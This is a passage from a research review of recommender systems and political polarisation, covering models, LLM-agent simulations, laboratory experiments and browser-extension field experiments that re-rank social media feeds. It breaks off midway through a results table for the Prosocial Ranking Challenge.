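In *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023) ask how a regulator could limit personalisation without deciding what everyone should read. In their model, a platform divides each user's feed between categories such as sport or left-leaning news. It earns a reward, such as clicks or advertising revenue, that depends on the user and the category. Without regulation, the platform learns which category earns the most from each user and shows them only that category.

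One obvious rule keeps every user's mix of content within a set distance of the average. Borgs and colleagues prove that this rule can put the whole burden on the minority. Suppose 70% of users want only left-leaning news, 30% want only right-leaning news, and no user's share of either may differ from the average by more than 35 percentage points. The platform earns most by leaving the majority's feeds unchanged and filling half of each minority user's feed with left-leaning news.

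Their preferred rule requires each category's share of a user's recommendations to be at least γ times its average share across all users, where γ runs from 0 (full personalisation) to 1 (the same mix for everyone). With γ at 0.5 in this example, left-leaning users get at least 15% right-leaning news and right-leaning users get at least 35% left-leaning news.

The polarisation tax turns this minimum into a price. For each user and category, the platform pays

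tax = η × (γ × average share − this user's share)

where η is the tax rate, and it pays nothing if the user's share meets the minimum. The tax therefore falls on missing exposure, and a platform can keep a feed fully personalised if it is willing to pay.

In an earlier proposal by Elisa Celis and colleagues, a regulator fixes upper and lower limits for each category. Borgs and colleagues object that the regulator would have to decide how the limits for fashion should compare with those for world events, and might force users to see content that nobody wants. Under their rule, the minimum instead depends on what other users see. In one version, an auditor calculates the tax afterwards from records of what the platform showed.

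The table applies these rules to the example, assuming that a user's preferred news earns the platform 1 and other news earns it nothing.

| Rule | Right-leaning news in majority feeds | Left-leaning news in minority feeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Within 35 points of the average | 0% | 50% |
| Minimum, γ = 0.5 | 15% | 35% |
| Tax, γ = 0.5, rate 1 | 0% | 41% |
| Tax, γ = 0.5, rate 1.5 | 15% | 35% |

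Borgs and colleagues prove that both groups share the burden under the strict minimum. The fourth row, which comes from solving their formula for this example, shows that a moderate tax may not have the same effect. With a moderate tax, the platform does best by changing only the minority's feeds, partly because this lowers the average share of right-leaning news and therefore the tax it owes on the majority's feeds. Both groups share the burden only if the tax rate is higher.

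A rule against filter bubbles can also remove a viewpoint from the platform if its minimum is too strict. In this example, if γ is above about 0.71, the platform earns the most by removing right-leaning news from every feed. This satisfies the rule because the average share is then zero, so the required minimum is zero too.

With the strict minimum in the third row, users also lose 21% of the value they would get from a fully personalised feed (15% for the majority and 35% for the minority). Borgs and colleagues found only a minor loss when they applied the tax to film ratings from 58 users of the MovieLens website, though it was larger where tastes differed more. But those ratings covered only films that people had chosen to watch, so even a less favoured genre could score fairly well, whereas a reader may value a newspaper from the opposing political side far less.

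The model does not represent opinions or feelings, so it can support a claim about exposure but not about hostility. It also assumes that tastes and the supply of content stay fixed. If a taxed platform dropped a minority category, or met the minimum with posts that users scrolled past, the tax would not preserve variety in any useful sense. Borgs and colleagues add that their formula treats a hate group's content the same as a protected minority's.

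### What creators learn to make

In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) treat users, creators and the recommender as one feedback system. Creators shift towards formats and topics that earn engagement, often emotional or sensational ones. The recommender gives more promotion to creators who get early attention, which makes it harder for newcomers to find an audience.

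For example, the angry post about the new tax outranked the calm one by 0.22 to 0.15, so a writer capable of either might learn to write the angry one. Eventually there might be few calm posts left to recommend, and re-ranking can only reorder existing posts. The same reasoning suggests that cutting the weight of a reply would gradually change what people write. This assumes that creators notice their reach and adapt to it. If the mix of new posts stayed the same for months after a large change in the weights, that assumption would be wrong.

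*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models how recommendations change both users and creators. It represents each user's tastes and each creator's style as a direction in space. When the recommender shows a user a creator, the user's tastes turn towards that creator's style if they like the creator and away from it if they dislike them. Under the settings of one simulation, a user whose tastes are 60 degrees from a creator's style turns about 2.4 degrees towards it, and a user 120 degrees away turns about 2.4 degrees further away. Creators move towards users who like them and away from those who don't.

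Suppose every creator has some chance, however small, of reaching every user. Lin and colleagues prove that if tastes and styles change slowly enough, almost every starting point eventually leads to a single cluster or to two clusters with opposite tastes. Adding a few random posts to everyone's feed, a common way to increase diversity, guarantees that every creator has this chance. Creators who all reach the same broad audience adapt to the same people and become more alike.

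Restricting each user to their closest matches can prevent creators from converging on one style or two opposite ones, because creators then adapt to separate audiences. In simulations with 50 creators and 100 users, Lin and colleagues scored the similarity of creators from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all their styles are identical or exactly opposite. The score was 1.00 with no restriction, 0.50 when users could see only their ten closest matches, and 0.35 when they could see only five. But restricting recommendations also reduced the variety within each user's recommendations from 0.42 to 0.00, so each user saw almost none of the variety that remained across the system.

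This result is more about variety than polarisation in the everyday sense, because a platform where everyone agreed would also score 1. The result depends on people continually moving away from content they dislike. When Lin and colleagues held some of the users' traits fixed, the clustering weakened, which they suggest may explain why real platforms are less polarised than the theorem predicts. The theorem also includes no estimate of how long the clustering takes. A platform could test the mechanism by showing users in some countries random posts for a year or more. If creators there remained as varied as creators elsewhere, the mechanism would be too weak or slow to matter for policy.

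### Wider diets that look more alike

Lin and colleagues found that narrow lists can keep a system varied. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) reach the complementary result that recommendation broadens what each person consumes but makes different people's consumption more alike.

The paper's simulated users each choose 20 items from 200, one at a time. An item's value to a user has a personal part and a common part, which reflects how much people in general value it. Users learn an item's value only by trying it, which also helps them estimate the value of similar items. In one of the paper's examples, a user who values an item at 0.5 then expects 0.25 from the most similar items and 0.125 from a less similar one, so they choose one of the most similar items next. If they value the first item at −0.5 instead, they expect −0.25 from the most similar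 items and −0.125 from the less similar one. The less similar item now looks better, but they are less sure of its value, so a cautious enough user will still choose one of the most similar items.

This narrowed users' choices over time even without a recommender. A recommender that told them about each item's common value led them to explore more widely, so their diets became more varied. But it also sent different people to many of the same items, so their diets overlapped more. As in the earlier example of two readers and four outlets, individual diversity rose while aggregate diversity fell.

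More variety did not always leave users better off. Among users who had no recommender and did not mind uncertainty, those who consumed the most varied content tended to get less value from it, because people often switched to something different after a disappointment.

Aridor and colleagues assume that the recommender knows each item's common value, the part that is the same for all users, and tells users what it is. A system that predicts clicks may instead offer more of what someone has already tried. People on opposite political sides disagree about what is good, so the common value may be smaller for political news than for films. In the model, a smaller common value makes users' diets less alike. The researchers built the model to explain an earlier study of film viewers, so its agreement with that study does not independently support it. An experiment could contradict the model if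 switching off recommendations made users' diets wider or more alike.

### Separate networks before separate opinions

Opinion-dynamics models focus on how people influence each other. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulate 500 people whose opinions lie between −1 and 1. Each initially follows about 15 others and receives ten recommended posts at a time. A person's opinion moves slightly towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of it and is unaffected by the rest. Someone at 0.2 who sees posts at 0.3, 0.5 and −0.6 moves towards the average of the first two, and may unfollow the author of the third and follow someone they agree with more.

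One simulation study compared recommending posts with similar opinions against recommending people with similar connections, across 1,024 combinations of settings with 36 runs each. When people changed their opinions and their connections at comparable rates, recommending similar opinions tended to split the network before it split opinions. In the runs that followed this order, people cut ties over disagreement 32% earlier than under recommendations based on connections.

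When the network split early, runs without reposting nearly always ended in agreement, but a substantial share of those with reposting ended in opposing camps. In runs that reached agreement, recommending similar opinions often helped the simulated society avoid a period of high polarisation beforehand.

If the model is right, a survey taken soon after a platform introduces a new recommender may be too early to detect a change in opinions, even if the network is already splitting. Zhao and colleagues suggest different remedies at different stages, such as recommending varied but not too distant opinions early in a debate and new connections once networks have hardened.

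The model's central assumption is that people ignore distant opinions, whereas Lin and colleagues assume that content people dislike pushes them away. These assumptions lead to different advice about showing people opposing views, which has no effect in the first model and backfires in the second. Experiments that measure people's opinions before and after they see such views can help decide between the two assumptions. Separately, the claim about timing could be wrong if opinions on platforms that recommend like-minded posts moved apart well before the networks did.

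### Balancing opinions without reading posts

Labelling posts by their politics can invite accusations of censorship. In *Content-Agnostic Moderation for Stance-Neutral Recommendations*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2024) test methods that use only records of which users saw or clicked on which items. They prove that no such method can guarantee a chosen balance of opinions. Two sets of recommendations can have identical records but contain different opinions, so a method that uses only the records cannot give each set the correction it needs.

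A method may still work if behaviour reveals opinion. Li and colleagues simulated 100 users and 3,000 items that were left-wing, centrist or right-wing. They tested giving every item equal exposure, and "dispersal", which looks for tight clusters of users and items, then replaces the last of a user's five recommendations with an item from another cluster. The table compares a balanced supply of items with one that is 80% left-wing. Distance starts at 0 for an equal three-way split and uses the same kind of measure as RADio. The first row is an idealised recommender that knows each user's politics. The popularity list replaces this recommender, while the other methods adjust its choices.

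| Method | Click rate, balanced supply | Distance, balanced supply | Click rate, 80% left-wing | Distance, 80% left-wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match users' politics | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Most popular items | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Equal exposure for every item | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Dispersal to similar clusters | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

Equal exposure worked well when the supply was balanced but made the imbalance worse when the left dominated it, because treating every item equally gives more exposure to whichever side publishes most. Dispersal improved the balance in both cases and reduced the click rate by 10–12%.

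The popularity row is relevant to proposals to restrict data because a popularity list needs no individual profiles. Ranking by popularity performed worst when one side supplied most of the items, and lost more than a third of the clicks. If it replaced profiling, a ban on profiling would therefore not protect plurality in a country where one party's supporters produce most of the news. Dispersal does better but needs detailed records of what each person has seen.

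The method also works only if the clusters reflect political opinions. In this simulation they did, because the underlying recommender matched people by politics. On a real platform, they might reflect language, region or football teams. Researchers could check this by labelling a sample of posts by political leaning before and after dispersal. If the political mix hardly changed, the method would have mixed the wrong groups.

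### Platforms populated by language models

In conventional simulations, simulated users follow a few simple rules. Some researchers now have language models play the users instead. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents this as a way to compare several interventions before testing any on people, since browser experiments are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access.

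In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a platform with 500 such users. Each had a biography based on a respondent to a large American election survey, and most of the results came from GPT-4o-mini. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. Each user's feed contained five posts from followed accounts and five popular posts from other accounts. The researchers ran every version five times.

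In the basic version, an average of about 92% of follows stayed within a party (−0.84 on a scale where −1 means all do and 0 means an even split). The most-followed 10% of users had at least three-quarters of all followers. Strong partisans had slightly more followers than others, but the correlation averaged only 0.11 and was almost zero in one of the five runs.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, in deliberately extreme forms:

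| Change | Main result |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts newest first | Attention much less concentrated, but strong partisans gained influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention somewhat less concentrated |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little effect |
| Favour posts with empathy and reasoning | Slightly more follows across parties and less influence for strong partisans, but slightly more concentrated attention |
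| Hide follower and repost counts | Little effect on these problems, but more following and reposting |
| Hide biographies | Little effect |

The chronological version had the largest effect. The most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203, and the Gini coefficient for followers, a 0-to-1 measure of inequality, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But people still mostly followed their own side. The bridging version moved the party score from −0.84 to −0.74, so about 87% of follows stayed within a party. Plurality and partisan separation therefore responded to different changes, and neither version improved every outcome.

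The chronological and bridging versions both differ from the proposals they are named after. The chronological version still showed five posts by strangers, which a feed limited to followed accounts would not. The bridging version used software that detects empathy and reasoning in the text, whereas Community Notes relies on approval from people who usually disagree with each other. The main measures did not include how users felt about the other party.

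Larooij and Törnberg argue that the problems come from the way sharing builds networks, and that they arise even without recommendation algorithms. This claim is stronger than the basic version of their simulation supports, because that version selected half of each feed by popularity. When they removed this ranking, the partisan separation remained but much of the inequality disappeared.

The results depend on a language model reacting to posts as the person in the biography would. It might reproduce a stereotype, such as following only Republicans because the biography describes a Republican. Two other language models produced similar patterns, but they may have learned the same stereotypes. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point. Recruiting real people with matching backgrounds to use the same simple platform would be a direct test. If they followed opponents much more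 often than the simulated users did, or if a newest-first feed left attention just as concentrated, the simulation would have misrepresented how people behave on such a platform.

### Feedback from one political side

A recommender can also drift because of who supplies its training data. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) study this in chatbots, which companies refine using people's reactions to their answers, in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. If Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots, and each chatbot learns from its own users, the chatbots could diverge and their audiences could separate further.

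To test the learning step, the researchers trained pairs of identical language models on simulated audience feedback. One copy's audience was 90% Democratic and the other's was 90% Republican. They then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies gave different answers to an average of 12%, 21% and 41% of the questions in the three model families tested, with five runs for each family. The differences matched the audiences' politics in every run, although for some models the pattern weakened with different prompts or unfamiliar subjects.

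In a separate test with one small model, the copies disagreed less when more of their feedback came from the general population. They disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, 16.9% when half the feedback came from the general population, and 3.8% when all of it did. Each figure comes from a single run, so the downward trend is more reliable than any one figure.

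They next simulated 5,000 users choosing among four chatbots. Small initial political differences between the chatbots could grow, and the chatbots usually kept their left-to-right order (the correlation between initial and final positions was 0.97). When the researchers randomly reassigned the feedback between chatbots, most of the separation disappeared, even though users' choices followed the same rule. Under plausible settings, whether the differences grew depended on how strongly users noticed political differences and how quickly the chatbots learned from feedback.

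An earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans supports the idea that politics affects which chatbot people choose. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. But Törnberg and colleagues have not shown that the differences this training creates would influence that choice. They propose a blind test in which people choose between the two trained copies. If Democrats and Republicans chose alike, the loop would not close, at least for differences of this size.

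The same mechanism could affect news apps with politically different audiences if each trained its recommender only on its own readers, though this study did not test recommenders. The proposed remedy would change the training data but not the objective. It requires feedback from a wider population, which a single company may not have. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that shared reference datasets or common standards could help companies coordinate without exchanging users' raw data. Someone would still have to decide whose views to include in the common pool and how to protect minority views within it.

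## Laboratory experiments with news and video recommenders

A laboratory experiment can test whether real people ignore views they dislike, as they do in one of the models, or move further away from them, as they do in another. The researchers build the recommender and randomly assign people to different versions of the ranking. Everyone uses the same site, with the same stock of articles or videos. If the versions differ in only one respect, that difference explains any gap between the groups that is too large to be chance. Participants don't interact on the site, so the treatment can't affect the comparison group. People took part in all these studies online, and "laboratory" refers to the researchers' control over the site.

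### What people choose when the list changes

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched an opening video, chose the next from four recommendations, and continued for up to five videos. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. Liberals and conservatives always began with a video from their own side, while moderates were randomly assigned a liberal or conservative one. Three experiments of this kind included about 6,000 Americans after exclusions.

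The slant raised the share of like-minded videos among liberals' choices by six percentage points and among conservatives' by twelve. Each person made at most four choices, so twelve points amounts to about half a video per person. The treatment was mild partly because the slant followed the last video watched, so one click on an opposing video reversed it. Someone clicking at random would pick a video from the opening video's side 75% of the time on the first choice, then 62.5%, 56% and 53% on the next three, an average of about twelve points above an even split.

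Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, used a stronger treatment with news about migration. They first asked about 3,100 people in Germany and the United States to rate articles, and trained their recommenders on the ratings. In the main experiments, 1,786 Germans and 1,306 Americans chose one article from a list of six, five times. The like-minded recommender offered articles that people with similar politics had rated well. The balanced one took half its articles from that pool and half from articles that other political groups had rated well. A third set of participants saw random articles. The table shows how many of the five articles people read were ones their own political group had rated well.

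| Participants | Like-minded | Balanced | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning Americans | 4.46 | 4.38 | 1.22 |
| Right-leaning Americans | 4.84 | 2.04 | 1.72 |
| Left-leaning Germans | 2.84 | 2.82 | 1.22 |
| Right-leaning Germans | 2.49 | 1.34 | 1.01 |
| Americans with little interest in politics | 4.99 | 5.00 | 1.68 |

Balancing the list changed what right-leaning people read but barely changed what others read. The researchers conclude that most users' own choices undid the balance. That may be partly true, but choice alone is hard to square with the last row, where every politically uninterested American in the balanced group read five matching articles out of five. Many articles were probably popular with several groups. If so, the "balanced" list contained less opposing material than its design implied.

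### Sliders for the reader

A platform could also let people adjust the list themselves. In late 2021, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues had 102 American voters rate 30 political articles each, which took about an hour (*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, 2024). Half of them could only vote articles up or down. The other half could also see what the system had inferred about their interests and politics, and could move sliders to change the amount and political slant of news on eleven topics.

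Each article had a rating from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). The researchers compared each person's top 200 recommendations at the start and end of the session. Extremeness, the average distance from zero, fell by 0.20 with sliders and 0.08 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people with sliders, extremeness fell by 0.40 for those who started with the most extreme lists and rose by 0.15 for those who started with the mildest.

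The range of political positions in the lists narrowed almost equally in both groups, by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. A list can become both less extreme and less varied, for instance if someone replaces a mix of far-left and far-right articles with centrist ones. More control therefore helped people get the kind of list they wanted, which for many was moderate and narrow.

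The study is small, with 34 people in each comparison by starting point, and none of the differences between the groups meets the researchers' stricter threshold for multiple tests. People without sliders mostly agreed that they had seen diverse political perspectives, but their agreement dropped substantially after they saw a chart of the articles' actual leanings. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's political opinions changed.

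### Opinions after one session

Liu, Hu and colleagues measured opinions a week before the session and again straight after it, scoring views on the policy from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In most comparisons the slanted recommendations had no significant effect. Both exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where conservatives finished 0.03 further to the right, and moderates who began with a conservative video finished 0.05 further. The recommendations had no consistent effect on affective polarisation or trust in the media.

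The survey seems to have been sensitive enough to detect a change in opinion. When slanted recommendations followed the opening video, moderates who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. The opening video's estimated effects were up to two or three times the smallest effect of slant that the researchers could reliably detect. Videos could apparently move opinions a little, but the slant may have changed too few of the videos people watched to make a difference.

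A fourth experiment, with 1,032 people, tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommenders radicalise people by offering increasingly extreme videos. Participants were each assigned a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions, but the videos' position on the minimum wage had a modest effect. The YouTube recommendations that the researchers collected also did not become more extreme from one video to the next, although these data did not reflect users' viewing histories.

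Ludwig, Müller and colleagues did find effects on opinion, mainly among people near the political centre. Compared with random articles, the like-minded recommender made centrists' views on migration more extreme by roughly 0.2 standard deviations in both countries, but had no significant effect on affective polarisation. In Germany, the balanced recommender left views on migration unchanged but reduced affective polarisation among centrists. The gap between their warmth towards their favourite party and towards the others was about 5.5 points smaller than with random articles. The estimated reduction was smaller for people further from the centre, and at the extremes the gap grew by about two points. This gives some support to models in which people move away from opposing views, but only for those with strong views, and the American data showed no significant effect of this kind.

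The cause of the German result is also unclear. Most Germans read nearly the same number of matching articles under the balanced and like-minded recommenders, but only the balanced one reduced dislike.

### The tone of the news

An earlier experiment, *Divided by the Algorithm?* (Ludwig, Grote and colleagues, 2023), tested whether emotional tone matters. The researchers gave 750 Germans news about refugees and migration from 39 outlets, including partisan sites on the left and right. For one group, a recommender chose articles similar to those the person had already read. For two other groups, the recommender multiplied this similarity by a tone score, which moved negative articles up the list for one group and neutral articles up for the other. A fourth group saw random articles.

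The version of the recommender a person used accounted for more than half of the variation in the tone of the articles they chose. But no version had a significant overall effect on people's dislike of political parties, how extreme their views on migration were, or how divided they thought Germany was.

Tone mattered only in combination with reading time. Compared with people who saw random articles, those who used the negative recommender were more affectively polarised the longer they read. With the neutral recommender, longer reading went with less extreme views on migration. The researchers interpret this as an effect of deeper reading, but they did not assign reading times. Someone who is already angry about migration may spend longer on negative articles. The survey also measured polarisation only after the session, so it can't show that anyone changed. The researchers tested twelve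 combinations of recommender, outcome and reading time, and two were significant. In twelve independent tests, chance would produce at least one significant result about 46% of the time. Randomly assigning people to read for either two or ten minutes would be a much better test.

### Moving hostile posts down

The experiments described so far varied the side or tone of the items. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, changed the ranking objective. They scored 405 political posts from Facebook on eight anti-democratic attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Each attitude received 1, 2 or 3 points, for a total between 8 and 24. On partisan hostility, for example, a post started at 1 point and gained one for name-calling and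 another for emotion or exaggeration. The calm post about the new tax would score 1, and a furious one that insulted its supporters 3.

In March 2023, 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans took part. Most were asked to read 60 of these posts in one of six simulated feeds, which took about seven minutes on average. The rest saw no feed. Everyone then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer, which the researchers reversed so that higher numbers meant more hostility. The average rating was about 75 out of 100. The table compares each of the other groups with the one whose feed ranked posts by engagement. The ranges are calculated from the reported standard errors.

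| Feed | Difference in hostility | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring posts moved down | −5.0 | −9.1 to −0.8 |
| High-scoring posts replaced | −4.5 | −8.6 to −0.3 |
| High-scoring posts blurred, with a warning | −3.2 | −7.1 to 0.7 |
| Balance of liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 | −5.0 to 3.1 |
| Chronological | −4.8 | −8.9 to −0.7 |
| No feed | −8.1 | −12.2 to −4.0 |

People who saw no feed were the least hostile, so the engagement feed seems to have raised hostility by about eight points. Moving high-scoring posts down prevented about five points of that increase. A chronological feed did about as well without any scoring. It differed from the feed with high-scoring posts moved down by only 0.2 points, but the margin of error was about 4.5 points in either direction, so one could still be noticeably better than the other.

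The design allowed 21 comparisons between pairs of groups. After a strict correction for that many comparisons, the engagement feed would differ significantly only from no feed. A second experiment by Jia and colleagues, run in June 2023 with 558 new participants, makes the result more convincing. It added a feed ranked by scores from the language model GPT-4, whose rankings agreed well with the human ones (a correlation of 0.75). Hostility was 5.5 points lower with GPT-4's ranking than with the engagement feed, and 5.9 points lower with the human ranking.

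In both experiments the effect was clearer among weak partisans than among strong ones. Time spent on the feed did not differ significantly, which is relevant to companies worried about losing their audience. The first experiment also measured support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election defeat, and none of the feeds changed it. Warnings on posts made people more likely to see the platform as a threat to free speech, but moving posts down the feed did not.

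### How much the null results rule out

Most of these experiments could not rule out that re-ranking a live feed changes warmth towards the other party by two points out of 100. The results for Jia's politically balanced feed are compatible with anything from a five-point benefit to a three-point harm. The German experiment on tone had fewer than 200 people per version, so the margin of error on its measure of affective polarisation was about four points either way. Jia and colleagues would have needed about 1,900 people per feed, roughly ten times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect.

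The video experiments gave more precise estimates, but of effects on policy opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on their 0-to-1 scale. A shift of 0.04 would mean about one person in six moving one step on every five-point question. Mildly slanted recommendations are therefore unlikely to have a large immediate effect on views about gun control or the minimum wage. This does not rule out a two-point change in warmth, which is a different outcome measured on a different scale.

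Short exposure would remain a limitation even if the estimates were more precise. Twenty-three minutes is long for this kind of research; the median exposure was 101 seconds in the comparable persuasion experiments that Liu, Hu and colleagues reviewed. But people use real recommenders for years, and the researchers say they cannot rule out slow effects or effects on a small, susceptible group.

Laboratory experiments can also overestimate effects. Every post in the feed that Jia and colleagues used was political. They cite estimates that politics makes up about 2% of posts on Facebook. Participants also answered the survey immediately after viewing the feed, when their reactions were strongest. The researchers suggest that the high share of political posts and the immediate survey may explain why they found an effect when a large 2020 experiment on Facebook found little.

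The choices were also artificial. Ludwig's readers had to pick one of six articles about migration and could not switch to another subject. In one of the video experiments, moderates who began with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less when the recommendations were slanted. On YouTube they might have left for another subject, and the slanted recommendations could then no longer have polarised them. Pappalardo and colleagues warn that rules about whom to include can also limit how widely a result applies. Jia's experiments excluded people who leaned towards neither party, and both of Ludwig's excluded anyone using a phone.

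Every item on these sites came from a stranger or an outlet, and people may react differently to an angry post shared by a friend or relative. The supply of items was also fixed, which Liu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of nearly all research on YouTube. The politicians and campaign groups whose posts Jia's ranking moved down never found out. If a platform applied the same scores for a year, they might write more calmly, or they might learn to avoid the phrases that GPT-4 penalises and remain just as hostile.

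## Field experiments that changed what real feeds reward

Moving hostile posts down reduced hostility in Jia's experiments, but participants saw only one short, entirely political feed. On a real feed, the same posts appear among football scores and friends' photographs, and people return every day. Testing a new ranking under those conditions generally requires the platform's collaboration, which is rare, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Two recent experiments did not need that collaboration because they changed the feed inside the user's browser.

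### How a browser extension re-ranks a feed

When someone opens X on a laptop, the browser requests posts from X's servers and receives a batch that X has already ranked. A browser extension, which the user installs, can intercept the batch before the page displays it. EurekAlert!, a science news service, compares the tool to an ad blocker. The extension sends the text of the posts to the researchers' server, where a classifier scores each one. The server returns the batch in a new order, and the person scrolls through it as usual.

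This takes time, and a slower feed could itself change how people behave. The larger of the two experiments therefore delayed every batch by half a second, including the control group's batches, which kept their original order. Adverts and posts without text stayed in their places.

A browser extension can reorder only the posts the platform sends, although researchers can add posts they have collected elsewhere. It does not affect phone apps, where most people use social media.

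### Hostile posts moved up and down on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, including Jia, 2025) tested the method on the feeds of 1,256 American X users before the 2024 presidential election. A language model checked political posts for the same eight anti-democratic attitudes and flagged any post that expressed at least four. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that 32% of the posts participants saw were political and that about a tenth of all posts met the threshold.

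After three days with the normal feed, participants entered one of two week-long trials, each with its own control group. One trial moved flagged posts far down the feed. The other added flagged posts that matched the person's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The day after the trial ended, people who had seen fewer flagged posts rated the opposing party 2.1 points warmer than their control group did (95% range 0.2 to 4.1). People who had seen more rated it 2.5 points colder than their control group did (0.2 to 4.8). Each estimate alone is compatible with almost no effect, but chance is less likely to produce two results of this size in the predicted directions.

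These figures measure warmth towards the other party, not the gap between the two parties. Anger and sadness also shifted by about four or five points out of 100 when people answered questions inside the feed, but the later survey found no lasting difference in emotions. Almost three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect from the extension, so it is unlikely that many guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

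The two trials changed the feed by very different amounts, but the changes in warmth were about the same size. Moving posts down cut people's exposure to flagged posts by 91%, whereas inserting posts raised it by 23%. For someone who saw the average of 158 posts a day, that means roughly 15 fewer hostile posts or four more. Perhaps adding an unfamiliar hostile post affects people's feelings more than removing a familiar one, or the wide margins of error hide a real difference between the effects. Either way, the results don't support the assumption that doubling the change in the feed doubles the change in feelings.

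The team moved flagged posts down the feed instead of deleting them because of what Jia, speaking to Northeastern University, called "censorship concerns". Anyone who scrolled far enough could still see them. But people spent a median of 19 minutes a day on the feed, so many would not have reached those posts, and a writer whose posts the model flagged would still lose most of their audience among these users.

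### Five new rankings on three platforms

Piccardi and colleagues tested one kind of ranking on one platform for a week, while Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. The project began as a contest that offered $60,000 in prizes and promised to test the winning algorithms on real users (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2024). The judges picked eight finalists from 21 entries, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge newsletter. Three entries reached the experiment, and the organisers added two rankings built on software from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped fund those two.

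| Ranking | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software scored highly for traits such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity and personal stories |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about politics or social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value |
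| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy expectations, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 outlets with high reliability ratings, matched to topics the person already saw, up to 15% of the day's posts |

The second ranking in the table used the formula

score = average of bridging traits − ½ × average of divisive rhetoric − ½ × average of toxicity

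where divisive rhetoric covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of scapegoating, outrage and alienation. Suppose that the furious post about the new tax also tells how the writer's shop nearly closed. Software might give it 0.55 for bridging traits, ahead of 0.50 for the calm post, because it contains a personal story. Uprank Bridging would then put the angry post first. If the angry post also scores 0.70 for divisive rhetoric and 0.40 for toxicity, its total under the longer formula is 0. A calm post with 0.10 and 0.05 on those measures scores 0.425 and comes first.

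None of the five rankings used the method behind Community Notes, which is based on agreement between people who usually disagree. The two Jigsaw rankings scored posts on their wording. Diverse Approval came closest, but it used a language model's predictions of what each party's supporters would like, and the team did not systematically check those predictions against the views of real Republicans and Democrats. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how a feed based on actual cross-party approval would perform.

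The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of the new rankings. Each new ranking had about 1,300 to 1,450 participants, and the control group, which kept the usual ranking, had about twice as many. Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the November election, and before the January inauguration.

### A small reduction in polarisation

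On average, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations (range of uncertainty about 0.003 to 0.051). The team had committed in advance to reporting this average. The index combined feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 points from an average of about 40, a change that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

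People became slightly warmer towards the other party (by 0.025 standard deviations) and slightly cooler towards their own (by 0.028). Each shift, taken separately, could be due to chance, so the result, like the earlier example of a narrowing gap, does not establish that people came to like their opponents more.

The next table shows the separate results. An asterisk marks a difference from the control group that is significant at the 5% level. "Experience" is an index of whether people had learned something useful, made meaningful connections or come across harmful content on the platforms. A lower score is worse. The last three columns show changes in minutes per day.

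| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
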